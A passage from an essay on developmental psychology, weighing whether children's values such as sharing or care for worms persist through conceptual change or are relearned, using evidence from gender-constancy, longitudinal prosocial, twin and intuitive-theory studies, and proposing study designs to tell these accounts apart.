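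The lessons were very effective at teaching children gender constancy. They also made the children better at telling appearance from reality, so the children had probably learned more than which answers to give. But the researchers found no effect on sex typing, which is how closely a child's preferences and beliefs match what is usual for their sex. They concluded that attaining constancy does not increase sex typing.

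That conclusion is too firm for a study of so few children. If the researchers compared two groups of 23, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.8 of a standard deviation or more, which is twice the size of the gaps in the Bristol follow-up. The result does count against the large effect that Kohlberg's theory might lead us to expect.

The experiment also bears on persistence, although it was not designed to test it. If learning the new concept had erased the children's old preferences, those who learned it should have become much less gender-typed than the others, and they did not. The sooner the test came after the lessons, the less time the children had to lose a preference and relearn it. But they also went home to the same parents and toys, so whatever at home had produced the preference before the lessons could have kept producing it.

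In *Differing levels of gender salience in preschool classrooms* (2010), teachers of 57 children aged three to five either drew attention to gender for two weeks or did not. By the end, the children whose teachers drew attention to gender held stronger gender stereotypes, rated the other sex less favourably and played with them less. If teachers can strengthen a preference in two weeks, a child could also relearn it quickly.

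### What parents, playmates, toys and hormones could supply

People disagree strongly about why boys and girls tend to like different toys, and Todd, Barry and Thommessen (2016) describe the origins as still uncertain. We don't need to settle this here. Parents, playmates, the toys available to children and biology are all possible common sources.

The evidence on parents' influence is mixed. In the dress study, parents' own tastes did not predict how gender-typed their children's outfits were, and none of the parents whose children insisted on such clothes reported encouraging it. But the study included only about 70 parents, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest link. Golombok and colleagues describe a study of girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a genetic condition that exposes them before birth to high levels of androgens such as testosterone. The girls' parents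 encouraged girl-typical play more than other parents did, but the girls who received more encouragement played that way less. Among children without the condition, those who received more encouragement showed more gender-typical play.

Hormones may also contribute to ordinary differences between girls. Hines, Golombok and colleagues (2002), in *Testosterone during Pregnancy and Gender Role Behavior of Preschool Children*, compared testosterone in mothers' blood during pregnancy with how 679 children from the same Bristol study played at three and a half. Girls whose mothers had more testosterone tended to play in more masculine ways, but there was no such relation in boys.

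If this relation is causal, hormones might give a girl a lasting inclination that draws her to trucks at two and model planes at thirteen, even if her early love of trucks does not contribute to the later interest.

The boys with the most feminine scores grew up around Bristol with the same television and much the same playground pressure as other boys, but ten years later they still felt less like other boys. Pressure that acts equally on all boys can't explain this difference. It must come from something that set these boys apart, such as their early preferences, their biology, their families or the way other people reacted to them. Golombok and colleagues thought their results fitted an explanation based on early hormones and social influences better than one based on children's concepts, but said they had not designed the study to decide between explanations.

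### Following each child through the change

Group averages could hide a brief loss of preference even if every child went through one. Suppose each child loses interest in gender-typed toys for three months after grasping that gender is constant, then learns the preference again. If children reach this point at ages spread evenly between three and seven, a span of 48 months, only about 6% of them are without the preference at any moment. The average preference would then be about 6% lower than otherwise and would barely change from year to year. If we aligned the data by the month each child grasped the concept, the average would drop to zero and recover three months later.

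A graph of this kind could show a lapse in the preference, or a sudden jump like the one Kohlberg's theory might predict. If it showed neither, it would seem unlikely that children had lost the preference and relearned it, but parents, playmates and toys might still have sustained it throughout. The Bristol questionnaires could not have shown a short lapse, because the last two were three years apart.

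No study seems to have done this for constancy and toy preferences. The diary study of toddlers came close, since it dated each child's first gender words, but those words come years before constancy, and the researchers compared play at only two ages. In *Gender and computers. II* (1995), girls aged five to nine who had attained constancy and knew many gender stereotypes were less keen on computers, especially if their constancy had recently increased. This suggests the time around the change matters, but the finding concerns one attitude, and the study did not track each girl's interest in computers before and after the change.

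Martin and Ruble describe a longitudinal study that tracked individual children's gender stereotypes from age five to ten. Each child's stereotypes were most rigid at five or six and more flexible two years later, and neither the timing nor the level of peak rigidity affected how they developed afterward. A similar study of constancy would need to film children at play and question them roughly monthly from about age three to seven. But answering questions such as whether a boy in a dress is still a boy some forty times might teach children that gender is constant.

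## Preschool sharing and adult concern for others

Nora's care for worms is a moral value, unlike her brother's love of trucks. The closest evidence on whether a moral value lasts comes from American children whom psychologists observed in preschool at age four or five and kept testing until they were 23 or 24. In *Consistency and Development of Prosocial Dispositions*, Eisenberg, Guthrie and colleagues (1999) report that the children who most often shared things unprompted tended to be more sympathetic as young adults. Prosocial behaviour is voluntary behaviour intended to benefit someone else, such as sharing, helping or comforting.

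### About two acts each

Observers watched each child for two minutes at a time over six to eleven weeks, for a total of two to four hours. They counted giving away something or letting another child use it as sharing. Helping included giving information, joining in with a task and, occasionally, comforting someone. For each act, the observers noted whether the child did it spontaneously or because another child wanted her to.

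A child who hands over a toy on request may just find it hard to refuse, and Eisenberg's earlier research suggested that the children who complied most were unassertive ones whom others had learned to ask. Giving up a toy unprompted requires a sacrifice, unlike telling someone where the crayons are. The preschoolers who shared this way most also referred more to other people's needs when they discussed moral dilemmas. They may well have shared for the other child's sake, and sharing for that reason would be a sign of a value.

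But the children rarely shared spontaneously. They averaged .023 acts per two-minute observation, or about two acts each over the whole period. If all the children had been equally inclined to share, and chance had decided how often they did so while being observed, about one in seven would have shared nothing and another one in seven would have shared four times or more. The scores must therefore depend a good deal on chance, which should make them poor predictors of anything twenty years later.

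### What sharing predicted

The researchers began with 37 children and followed 32 of them, half of them girls, through eleven rounds of testing. At nine to twelve, the children earned eight nickels and could secretly put some in a collection for poor children. As teenagers, they could help the experimenter by filling in extra questionnaires at home and posting them back. Later rounds relied more on questionnaires, including some that friends answered. The table shows when these measures were related to spontaneous sharing at preschool, at the 10% significance level or better.

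| Measure | Related at ages | Not related at ages |
|---|---|---|
| Nickels given to charity | 9–10, 11–12 | |
| Questionnaires posted back | 17–18 | 13–14, 15–16 |
| Mother's report of helping | 15–16, 17–18 | 13–14 |
| Own report of sympathy | 13–14 to 21–22 | 23–24 |
| Friends' reports of sympathy | 19–20 to 23–24 | |
| Own report of helping, responsibility and consideration, combined | 21–22, 23–24 | |

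With 32 people, a correlation has to be about .30 to be significant at the 10% level and .35 at the usual 5% level. The correlations in the table were therefore probably at least moderate in this sample, but the sample is too small to show how strong they are in general. If the observed correlation is .35, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about .6. The researchers also tested many combinations of measures and ages, so a few of the correlations may be due to chance.

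The other kinds of preschool kindness predicted much less. Spontaneous helping and sharing on request were significantly linked to later measures no more often than chance would produce. Children who often helped on request later reported less distress at other people's troubles, and at one age their friends rated them as slightly less sympathetic.

The researchers had expected spontaneous sharing to predict later concern and the other three kinds not to, so they didn't pick the best of four measures afterwards. The result also makes it less likely that children who like to please adults had simply grown up to give pleasing answers, because sharing and helping on request should then have predicted those answers too. *A construct divided*, a commentary on prosocial development, accepts the study as support for lasting individual differences but notes that the pattern is not always consistent.

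A follow-up, *Prosocial development in early adulthood* (2002), extended the testing to age 25 or 26. Adults' concern for others was again related to their empathy and prosocial behaviour when they were much younger.

### Three ways to become a sympathetic adult

Suppose Nora is in this preschool and gives her spade to a boy who has none. On the persistence account, she minds that he has no spade, and this concern leaves a state in her that still affects how she treats people at 24. By then she thinks about people in terms of rights, duties and circumstances she had no idea of at four. The study offers some support for this account. The children's early sharing was related to their sympathy in later years but generally not to how they reasoned about moral dilemmas, so sympathy might last while the reasoning around it changes.

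The researchers also tested whether sympathy at 15 to 18 could account for the link between early sharing and adult prosocial behaviour. It largely could, although only one of six analyses reached the 5% level on the strictest test. Helping in adolescence did not account for the link between early sharing and adult sympathy. These results suggest that sympathy connects early sharing with adult prosocial behaviour, but it could do so whether the teenagers had kept it since preschool or acquired it at twelve.

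On the relearning account, Nora shares at four because her parents praise it, stops at eight, and becomes kind again at fifteen under the same parents. Eisenberg and her colleagues think continuity in upbringing probably contributed to their results. They cite a study in which parents' child-rearing when a child was five predicted the child's empathy at 31, but the same parents were presumably still around when the child was fifteen. They also admit that families who took part for so long may have been unusually helpful, and such families could go on teaching helpfulness for years.

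A common source could also be a trait of the child, such as an inborn capacity for self-control. She has to resist keeping a toy in order to share it, so self-control might make her generous at four and considerate at 24. Children who shared more in preschool rated themselves as less impulsive at 19 or 20, with a correlation of −.40. Eisenberg and her colleagues suggest that lasting differences in sympathy, self-control and concern for others all contribute.

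Early sharing was unrelated to empathy at nine to twelve but related to sympathy from thirteen onwards. This doesn't show that the children lost their concern for others and relearned it, because the two questionnaires measured different things. The empathy questionnaire also picked up distress at other people's feelings, which doesn't necessarily make anyone kind. Some of the children answered both questionnaires at 13 or 14, and their early sharing was related to sympathy but not to empathy. At nine to twelve, the early sharers were also still giving away more of their nickels.

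However, only the 19 children who posted back the extra forms as a favour answered both questionnaires at 13 or 14, so the researchers were comparing sympathy within an unusually helpful group.

### What twins add

Eisenberg's study could not separate genes from upbringing, because the children got both from the same parents. Comparing identical and fraternal twins helps separate the two. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, a study of South Korean twins, explains that identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins half. If identical twins are more alike in kindness than fraternal twins, genes probably contribute. Shared environment is anything else that makes twins alike, such as how their parents raised them. Non-shared environment is anything that makes even identical twins differ, including an illness or a friend that only one of them has, and measurement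 error.

Researchers can study stability in the same way by comparing one twin's score at two with the *other* twin's score at seven. Suppose this correlation is .40 for identical twins and .25 for fraternal twins. The genetic contribution counts in full for identical twins and by half for fraternal ones, while shared environment counts in full for both, so

genetic contribution = 2 × (.40 − .25) = .30

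shared environment = .40 − .30 = .10

If each child's own scores at two and seven correlate .45, the remaining .05 comes from lasting influences that affected only one twin.

There are two simple models of how genes could produce the .30. Let A(t) be the total effect of a child's genes on her kindness at age t. In the first model, a single genetic influence, G, acts at every age, though its strength w may vary:

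A(t) = w(t)G

In the second, some of the genetic influence at each age carries over from the age before, and the rest is new:

A(t) = bA(t − 1) + new influence

In the first model, the genes that make a child kinder than others at two do the same at seven, so the genetic effects at the two ages correlate perfectly. In the second, the correlation weakens with each year between the two ages. If b is .8 and the overall spread stays the same, the correlation is .80 after one year and .33 after five. The contrast is the same as that between a plateau and a decline in attachment scores, but it concerns only genetic effects.

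In *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, Knafo and Plomin (2006) studied 9,424 pairs of twins. Parents rated the twins' prosocial behaviour at ages two, three, four and seven. The table shows the share of the differences between children that each influence accounted for. The third share is one minus the sum of the first two.

| | Age 2 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | .32 | .61 |
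| Shared environment | .47 | .03 |
| Non-shared environment and error | .21 | .36 |

Genetic effects contributed to both continuity and change, which fits a mixture of old and new influences better than a single unchanging one. Parents might have exaggerated how alike their twins were at two, since a parent who thinks well of everyone will rate both twins highly. But teachers' ratings largely confirmed the strong genetic effect and weak effect of shared environment at seven.

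A child has the same DNA at seven as at two, so a new genetic influence must come from genes that have started to matter. *Longitudinal Israeli Study of Twins* raises the question of whether these genes affect thinking abilities, temperament or both. In *The special role of middle childhood in self-control development*, Pener-Tessler, Markovitch and Knafo-Noam (2022) used mothers' reports on 1,889 twins at up to five ages between three and eleven. They found a similar pattern for self-control, with new genetic influences appearing at about six and a half and carrying over to later ages. Self-control isn't a value, but it may help explain why Eisenberg's early sharers became considerate adults.

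The low estimate for shared environment at age seven makes one kind of relearning less likely. If children differed mainly because some parents kept teaching kindness and others neglected it, twins in the same family should have been alike whether or not they were identical. But a twin study cannot detect a lesson that nearly all parents teach, because it produces no differences between families. Parents may also treat a kind child differently from an unkind one. According to the paper on the Israeli twins, Knafo and Plomin found that genes explained a substantial part of the link between negative parenting and less prosocial behaviour.

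### Why stable genes do not show a stored value

In the second model, a statistical effect of genes carries over from one year to the next. This can easily sound like persistence, but it can happen in two ways. A gene might make a girl unusually upset by other children's crying at three, so that she learns to comfort them and keeps the habit. Or the same gene might make her easily upset at three and again at seven, with nothing she learned at three affecting her at seven. Both histories can give the same value of b. In the second, the gene is a common source, like the families in the attachment example who retaught their children to care every year.

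A strong genetic effect isn't evidence against persistence either. If genes lead some children to acquire a value early and those children then keep it, the value's later effects also count as genetic.

Differences between identical twins are more useful here. Suppose one twin spends a month in hospital at three and comes home more caring than her sister. If she is still more caring at seven, their genes and shared home cannot explain the difference. She may have retained something from that month, or a continuing influence her sister lacks, such as a kind friend, may be maintaining the difference. Knafo and Plomin found that non-shared environment contributed mainly to change, so most differences of this kind seem not to have lasted. This is weak evidence against persistence in the twins' early years, because some of those differences were only measurement error, and a twin who is no longer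 more caring than her sister may still care about others.

Twin studies of values in the narrower sense of what people say is important to them provide little evidence so far on whether values last. Döring, Uzefovsky and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in middle childhood*, measured the values of 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins at only one age. A single measurement can show that genes affect what a child values at seven, but not whether she will still value it at twelve. Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed the published twin studies of values and noted that there had been little research on where values come from.

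### Asking children what matters to them

Outside twin studies, other researchers have asked the same children about their values several times. Most use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as abstract goals that guide behaviour in many situations. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Self-transcendence, which includes care for others, lies opposite self-enhancement, the pursuit of achievement and power. Openness to change lies opposite conservation, which includes tradition and conformity.

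Cieciuch, Davidov and Algesheimer (2016), in *The Stability and Change of Value Structure and Priorities in Childhood*, gave 801 Polish children a picture-based survey three times, a year apart. The children were seven to eleven at the start. Their answers fitted Schwartz's circle each time, and their priorities were moderately stable. Döring, Daniel and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Value Development from Middle Childhood to Early Adulthood*, add that stability increased between the ages of seven and eleven. They also report correlations of .75 to .87 in adults over two months, so even adults' answers shift a little in that time.

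*Middle childhood development in personal values* (2023) reports a similar result from 298 children surveyed in four annual waves. Rank-order stability was higher at older ages and lower over longer intervals. Part of the increase with age may come from children learning to answer more consistently. *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood* reports that individual children's answers fitted the circle best at nine or ten, and less well before and after.

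Vecchione, Döring and colleagues followed 310 Italian sixth-graders for six months, measuring their values and behaviour every three months (*Reciprocal relations across time between basic values and value-expressive behaviors*). The children's values predicted their later behaviour, and there were signs that their behaviour also affected their values. Behaviour may therefore also help a value last. If Nora goes on sharing because her school expects it, the sharing may renew her concern for others, which would count as maintenance.

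On average, the Polish children also came to value conservation less and openness more, while self-transcendence rose, dipped slightly and rose again. *Value development during adolescence* (2019) reports that adolescents come to put more weight on values that focus on themselves and less on those that focus on others. These surveys measure priorities, so if concern for others falls and later recovers, that doesn't necessarily mean it lapsed and was relearned. If Nora started to care more about adventure at thirteen, helping people would move down her list even if she cared about them as much as before.

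The intervals are also short compared with the 19 years of Eisenberg's study. Even *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (2026) covers only four years. Most children stay in the same family and culture for that long, which could explain the stability here, as it could for attachment.

### Is the value there at the start?

A value can persist only once a child has it. Döring and colleagues describe a girl of six and a half who tells her father, after he says that love is the most important thing, that having fun comes first and then love. She was about as young as any child in whom researchers had documented values in Schwartz's sense. Younger children have goals, but these may be more concrete forerunners of adult values. For example, a three-year-old may want to cheer up her friend without a general wish to help people.

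Toddlers respond to other people's distress. *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, by Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, reports how 409 pairs of twins reacted when their mother or an examiner pretended to be hurt. Empathy and prosocial behaviour increased between 14 and 36 months, and children who showed more at one age tended to show more later.

It is less clear whether a toddler's kind acts come from a single disposition. *Prosocial behavior in toddlerhood and early childhood* reports that at 18 months, children who picked up a pen for an adult unprompted were no more likely than others to share a snack unprompted. At three years, children who helped unprompted with dropped crayons were more likely to help an adult who was sad about a broken doll, as were children who shared their snack. *The prosocial personality and its facets* (Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues,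 2015) reports that by age seven, mothers' ratings of sharing, helping, kindness and concern were all positively correlated.

Some psychologists look for the beginnings of concern for others in infancy. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies under a year old preferred a character who had helped another up a hill to one who had pushed it down. Many people took this as a sign that moral evaluation begins before children can speak. But a large replication by ManyBabies, a collaboration between infant research laboratories, did not find the preference. Defenders of the original result could argue that a difference in procedure hid the preference, or that it is weaker than the first study suggested. Either argument would need new evidence, and without it these studies cannot establish when concern for others begins.

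Even a reliable preference would not show that babies care about anyone. A baby might reach for the helper because it seems safer company, much as someone might prefer an honest shopkeeper without wanting to give him anything. If babies were born with a concern for others, that would support a common source as much as it would support persistence.

Eisenberg's study starts late enough to avoid most of this problem, but sharing keeps changing after preschool. *Developmental Differences in Prosocial Behavior Between Preschool and Late Elementary School* (Flook, Zahn-Waxler and Davidson, 2019) compared 46 children of about five with 52 of about ten. The younger children shared fairly evenly with different people, while the older ones gave more to some than to others. A ten-year-old who gives less to a stranger may care less about strangers than she did at five, or she may have learned to weigh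 who needs or deserves what. The study was cross-sectional, so it cannot show whether any child's earlier concern lasted through the change.

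## Adults who keep the child's concept beside the new one

Experiments on adults' scientific beliefs suggest that childhood concepts often stay in use for life. When we explain Nora's care as either persistence or relearning, we assume that her old idea of a worm is gone. If she still uses it, her care may never have had to transfer to her new one.

### Two hundred statements

In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), Shtulman and Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The statements covered five concepts in each of ten domains, including astronomy, germs and physiology. A young child's theory gives the same answer as science for half of the statements and the opposite answer for the other half. The table shows four statements about what is alive. They come from an earlier version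 of the experiment, with 65 students, which Shtulman and Valcarcel reported in *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011).

| | True in science | False in science |
|---|---|---|
| **True to a young child** | Fish are alive | The sun is alive |
| **False to a young child** | Coral is alive | Rocks are alive |

The students made more mistakes and took almost half a second longer when the two theories disagreed, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. The conflict appeared for 86% of the 50 concepts and in nearly every student.

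Shtulman and Legare (2020), in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations*, report an effect size (partial eta squared) of .91 for accuracy and .74 for speed. This measure is the variation due to the type of statement, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation in how strongly the type affected different students. Values this high mean the effect was very consistent across students, not that the delay was long.

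In some domains, the students may never have learned the new theory. In the 2011 version, they got about half of the mechanics and evolution statements right when the old and new theories disagreed, which is no better than guessing. Those results can't show that an old theory survives beside a new one. Physiology is a better case, because most children know by about eight that plants are alive. The students got 94% of the physiology statements right when the theories agreed and 71% when the theories disagreed.

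### Professors in a hurry

In *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) timed students and university biology professors as they sorted things into living and nonliving. The students were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals, and with moving nonliving things than with still ones. The professors made the same kinds of error, even though they had had decades to get used to the idea that plants are alive. They had less trouble with plants than the students did, but Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology* reports that they did little better than the students with clouds and rivers.

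Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) found a similar effect with explanations that give natural things a purpose. Young children readily accept that rain falls so that flowers can drink, and most adults reject such explanations when they have time to think. When hurried, professional physical scientists were more likely to accept them, including the idea that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion.

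Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the 200 statements to 104 students and 48 older adults (average age 65). The conflicting statements delayed the students by 0.36 seconds and the older adults by 0.69. Older people are slower in general, but the older adults took only about a quarter longer than the students on statements where the theories agreed. The childhood theories had apparently not faded in the extra forty-five years.

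Ten of the older adults were science professors. They made far fewer mistakes than the others, and their delay was 0.46 seconds, compared with 0.72 for non-professors. The difference in delay wasn't significant, but a study of ten professors could easily miss a real one. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, add that the scientists in all three studies may not have been experts on the items, since a string theorist, for example, may think about moss no more often than anyone else.

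### What the delay means

Shtulman believes that the scientific theories people learn "mask, rather than replace" their childhood intuitions (Occidental College, *science fact or fiction*). Someone who reads the statement "coral is alive" has both the childhood and the scientific answer available and must hold back the childhood one, which takes time and sometimes fails.

Perhaps people instead learn surprising facts less well and take longer to retrieve them. Scientific American mentions this possibility but counters that the students with the most correct answers were especially slow on the conflicting statements. However, careful people may be both slower and more accurate, whether or not they still hold the child's concept. In Shtulman and Legare's study of 134 students, those who had taken more science courses were slightly faster on such statements, as we would expect if practice makes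 the facts easier to retrieve.

Shtulman and Young's experiment is a better test of this explanation. They gave 138 students a seven-minute lesson on either life or matter and tested them on both subjects before and after. In the subject they had studied, the gap in accuracy between conflicting and other statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. Their answers also became faster, but they sped up just as much in the subject they had not studied, so the lesson itself had not reduced the delay. If the students had only had trouble retrieving the science, going over it minutes earlier should have sped up their answers more in the subject they had studied.

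The wording of the statements could also matter. People hear "alive" with "tiger" more often than with "oak", and this alone might make the statement about tigers easier to judge. Shtulman and Legare measured how often such words appear together in published documents. They also asked students how far each thing moves by itself, has goals and senses its surroundings, which is roughly what a young child means by "alive". For statements about matter, they asked whether each thing can be seen, felt and lifted. These ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy between statements and 26% of the variation in speed, while the word counts explained 10% and 5%. The comparison favours the ratings somewhat, because they came from the same students who judged the statements. Still, wording seems unlikely to explain most of the effect.

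A student may also hesitate over "air has weight" because she knows two meanings of "weight" and wonders which one the researcher wants. Shtulman and Legare reply that scientists show the delay too, but scientists also know the everyday meaning. The lesson experiment is better evidence against this explanation, because students were told which meaning to use and the delay remained. For our purposes, the explanation hardly differs from Shtulman's, because a student who has to choose between two meanings still has the old one.

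Brain scans can show that there is a conflict without always showing what is in conflict. Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016), in *Bundles of Contradiction*, describe a study in which people watched films of a large and a small ball falling. Among those who knew that both should fall at the same speed, correct films produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area that helps to detect errors and conflicts. Their brains seemed to detect an error or conflict even though they called these films natural. Physics experts showed similar activity when they looked at electric circuits that seem right but cannot work. Potvin (2017), in *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, also argues from scans and response times that old and new conceptions coexist. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* cites more recent scans which suggest that adults' brains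 still encode the idea that moving things are alive.

When people with Alzheimer's disease are asked what it means to be alive, they tend to mention movement, and many say that the sun is alive and flowers are not. They give these answers even without time pressure, and they do as well as other people their age on equally demanding questions about physical objects. The disease therefore seems to have removed the scientific theory and left the child's theory in place.

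Adults who seem to have kept the child's theory might instead have formed it again. The sun still seems to move across the sky, and someone who has lost her knowledge of biology could conclude from this that it is alive, just as she did at four. The question of persistence or relearning therefore applies to the old concept as well as to the value. Shtulman and Harrington suggest that everyday experience and expressions such as "sunrise" keep reinforcing intuitive theories, which would be a form of maintenance. Shtulman and Lombrozo think people keep the old theories mainly because the theories remain useful. For example, it is quicker to explain a giraffe's neck by what the neck is good for than by the history of the giraffe's ancestors.

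### A value that never had to move

Children and biologists both consider worms alive, so these results don't apply directly to Nora, whose old mistake was to think of a worm as a somebody. *Core intuitions about persons co-exist and interfere with acquired Christian beliefs* (Barlev, 2015) comes closer to her case. Barlev gave religious believers a similar set of statements and argues that their ordinary intuitions about persons remain beside what they have learned about God, and interfere with it. Nora also has good reason to keep her concept of a somebody, because she uses it every day with her friends. For the old mistake to persist, she would only have to keep applying that concept to worms when she isn't thinking about biology.

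Suppose she still has the child's concept. She sees a worm on the pavement, for a moment sees it as somebody who is lost, and stoops. If you ask her why, she talks about soil and ecosystems. Her care meets Martin and Deutscher's condition, but her case is not evidence that a value can survive the loss of the concept it depended on, because she never lost the concept. If she stopped seeing worms this way altogether, she might stop caring about them too.

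The timed studies don't show that adults keep a childhood value beside a newer one, because they tested people's beliefs, not their values. An adult may hesitate over whether coral is alive without caring about coral.

Shtulman and Lombrozo describe an experiment by Eugene Subbotsky that at least involved a choice. He showed adults a wooden box that seemed to damage a postage stamp after he cast a "magic spell". All of them said it was a trick, but a third refused to put in their driving licence and two-thirds refused to put in their passport. Those who refused may have acted on a belief in magic that they denied. However, a trick box could also damage a passport, and they had nothing to gain by taking the risk.

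Preston and Epley (2009) measured people's quick evaluations of science and God. Participants read a passage that supported or challenged the Big Bang theory, then sorted words into good and bad while "science" or "God" flashed up too briefly for them to notice. After the supportive passage, "science" made them relatively faster at recognising good words, and after the challenging one the pattern reversed. So a fast evaluation may reflect what a person has just read rather than what she valued as a child.

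### Timing an evaluation

A test for values could borrow the design of the timed studies. Suppose a woman cared about living things as a child, when she took "living" to mean moving by itself, and says that she still does. Researchers would show her things that count as living under only one of the two concepts, such as a small robot (the child's) and coral (the biologist's). They would mix these with things like frogs and forks, which are classified the same way under both. For each one, she would say whether it would matter, for the thing's own sake, if somebody crushed it. She would have about a second to answer half the questions and as long as she liked for the rest.

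| Her value depends on | Hurried answers | Unhurried answers |
|---|---|---|
| The old concept only | The robot matters and the coral doesn't | The same, unless she corrects herself |
| The new concept only | The coral matters and the robot doesn't, apart from slips | The coral matters and the robot doesn't |
| Both concepts | Slow and mixed, with the robot often mattering | Mostly the coral |

Only coexistence predicts the result in the first row. Persistence through the change, maintenance and relearning all predict the second, since each ends with a value that depends on the new concept. The test could therefore show whether her value had come to depend on the new concept, but not how that happened. In the third row, part of the value still depends on the old concept, and the rest could have been carried over to the new one or learned again.

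The slips in the second row may only be misclassifications. A woman whose value depends entirely on biology might still neglect the coral when hurried because she momentarily forgets that it is alive, even though her value hasn't changed. Shtulman and Legare's students correctly said that grass is alive 88% of the time and that fire isn't alive 77% of the time, which suggests how often to expect such slips. If hurried adults dismissed grass in about 12% of their answers, slips could explain all of those cases, but at 60% the value would seem to depend on the old concept.

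A strict time limit would cause more slips, so each person should also classify the same objects as alive or not alive under the same limit. The most informative answers would come from people who correctly say that coral is alive and, just as quickly, say that crushing it wouldn't matter.

Researchers would also have to check that each adult has the new concept. *Environmental judgment in early childhood*, which compares children's judgments about the environment with their understanding of living things, counts a child as understanding that plants are alive only if she answers correctly about both a flower and a tree. A child who guessed would pass only a quarter of the time, and more items would lower that chance further.

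People may want to protect coral because it is beautiful and a robot because it is expensive, so the test would need many objects of each kind, matched for beauty and price. People might also feel brief sympathy for anything that moves, even if they never cared about living things as children. To rule that out, researchers would have to give the same test to adults who had shown no such care at five.

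## Study designs that could separate persistence from relearning

To find out how an adult's value came to depend on a new concept, researchers would have to watch children while their concepts change. They would also need designs in which persistence, maintenance, relearning and coexistence predict different results.

### A three-month dip

Suppose researchers score each child's concern for worms from 0 to 100, based on her choices, effort and feelings. While she thinks of worms as little persons, she scores 80. When she replaces that idea with a biological understanding, her score falls to 20 for three months and then returns to 80. Children make this change at ages spread evenly over the 36 months from six to nine.

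In a cross-sectional study of children between those ages, one child in twelve is in the dip (3/36), so the average score is (11 × 80 + 20)/12 = 75. Every child loses three-quarters of her care for a while, yet seven-year-olds score only 5 points lower on average than five-year-olds. The researchers might notice a few scores of 20 and assume that those children had never cared about worms. Petersen (2024), in *Reexamining Developmental Continuity and Discontinuity in the 21st Century*, argues that cross-sectional designs cannot establish either continuity or discontinuity.

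A longitudinal study with yearly visits does only a little better. Each three-month dip has a one-in-four chance of containing a visit, so the study misses three-quarters of them. In the remaining children, it finds one low score between two high ones, which looks like the child had a bad day. Petersen prefers three or more measurements because they help separate real change from measurement error, but adding years to the study would not catch more of these dips, since each child has only one.

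The researchers can learn more from the same yearly visits by centring each child's record on her own date of change, as in the example about toy preferences.

Suppose researchers test the concept at every visit and count from the first visit at which each child passes. A quarter of the children are still in the dip at that visit, so the average score is 65, compared with 80 a year earlier and a year later. This drop is three times as large as the one in the cross-section, and it appears when children first pass the concept test. The researchers would still have to check individual scores to tell whether a quarter of the children had lost 60 points each or all of them had lost 15.

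Developmental researchers often want to know when a change starts or stops (McNeish, 2023), and statisticians have models for changes that come at different times in different people. *Multiphase Structured Latent Curve Models for Count Response Data* describes early grammar as a fast phase followed by a slower one. The switch seems to come between 27 and 39 months for the group as a whole, but the timing may vary widely from child to child.

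### How often to visit

Psychologists call frequent observation throughout a period of change the microgenetic method. In *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008) examined how frequent the observation needs to be. Eleven families kept daily diaries of which of 32 movement skills, such as crawling and standing, their babies had shown. The researchers then deleted days from the diaries to imitate less frequent observation.

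In the daily records, only 16% of the skills changed in a single abrupt step. The rest switched between present and absent 13 times on average, and one baby switched between standing and not standing 21 times. When Adolph and colleagues kept only one day a month, 91% of these variable records looked like a single step. *How the Speechome Recorder Can Change Our Understanding of Developmental* reports a similar distortion in one girl's use of "will" and "going to", which followed curves in the full recordings but straight lines in monthly samples.

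Concepts may come and go in the same way. A girl might explain a worm's behaviour by its nerves on Monday and by its homesickness on Thursday, and a study that tested her once a month could record a single switch and give it the wrong date. It might then be better to centre her record on a period of wavering than on one day.

Monthly visits would catch a three-month dip about three times, but they would miss roughly half of all dips that lasted two weeks. Adolph and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers need to know the shape of a change to decide how often to look, but can only learn its shape by looking. One way around this would be to observe a few children daily first.

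Frequent visits have drawbacks. One family in the diary study gave up after three months because the parents found it too gruelling. Timmons and Preacher (2015) mention practice effects, dropouts and harder recruitment. The researchers could visit monthly at first and weekly once a child starts to waver. They could also test a second group only at the beginning and end, to see whether the repeated questioning had changed the children.

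The date of change also depends on which milestone one picks. *Child development with the D-score* reprints a classic record of babies learning to walk, in which Martin walked with help at 21 weeks and Carol at 37, but both walked alone at 50 weeks. Different tests of a concept can also give different results. In the first experiment in *Testing the stability of theory of mind* (Poulin-Dubois, Azar and colleagues, 2020), infants' apparent grasp of other people's beliefs and intentions at 14 and 18 months was unrelated to their understanding of false beliefs at age four or five. Researchers should therefore date the change using several tests of the new concept and check whether a dip appears with each date.

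### Lost, or only out of use

Even if the dip appears just after each child acquires the new concept, the children may not have lost the value. A girl who has just stopped thinking of worms as somebodies may not know how her care applies to them, or what the researcher means by asking whether a worm minds being stepped on. Her score would then fall even though she still had everything she had stored at five.

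If the child says she doesn't care but still steps round the worms, her score probably fell because she became less able to express her care. A reminder that doesn't teach her to care, like the shock that revived forgotten fears in rats, might bring the care back. It would also help to know whether anyone taught her to care during the three months before her score recovered.

Conversely, a steady score can hide the loss of a value, because people can keep doing the same thing for different reasons. Petersen cites the developmental psychologist Jerome Kagan's example that a baby of eight months may cry from hunger, while an eight-year-old may cry to escape a restriction. Nora might still rescue worms at eight because her mother expects it, even though she no longer cares about them herself. So the researchers should also watch her when her mother is away and when a rescue would make her late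 for something she enjoys.

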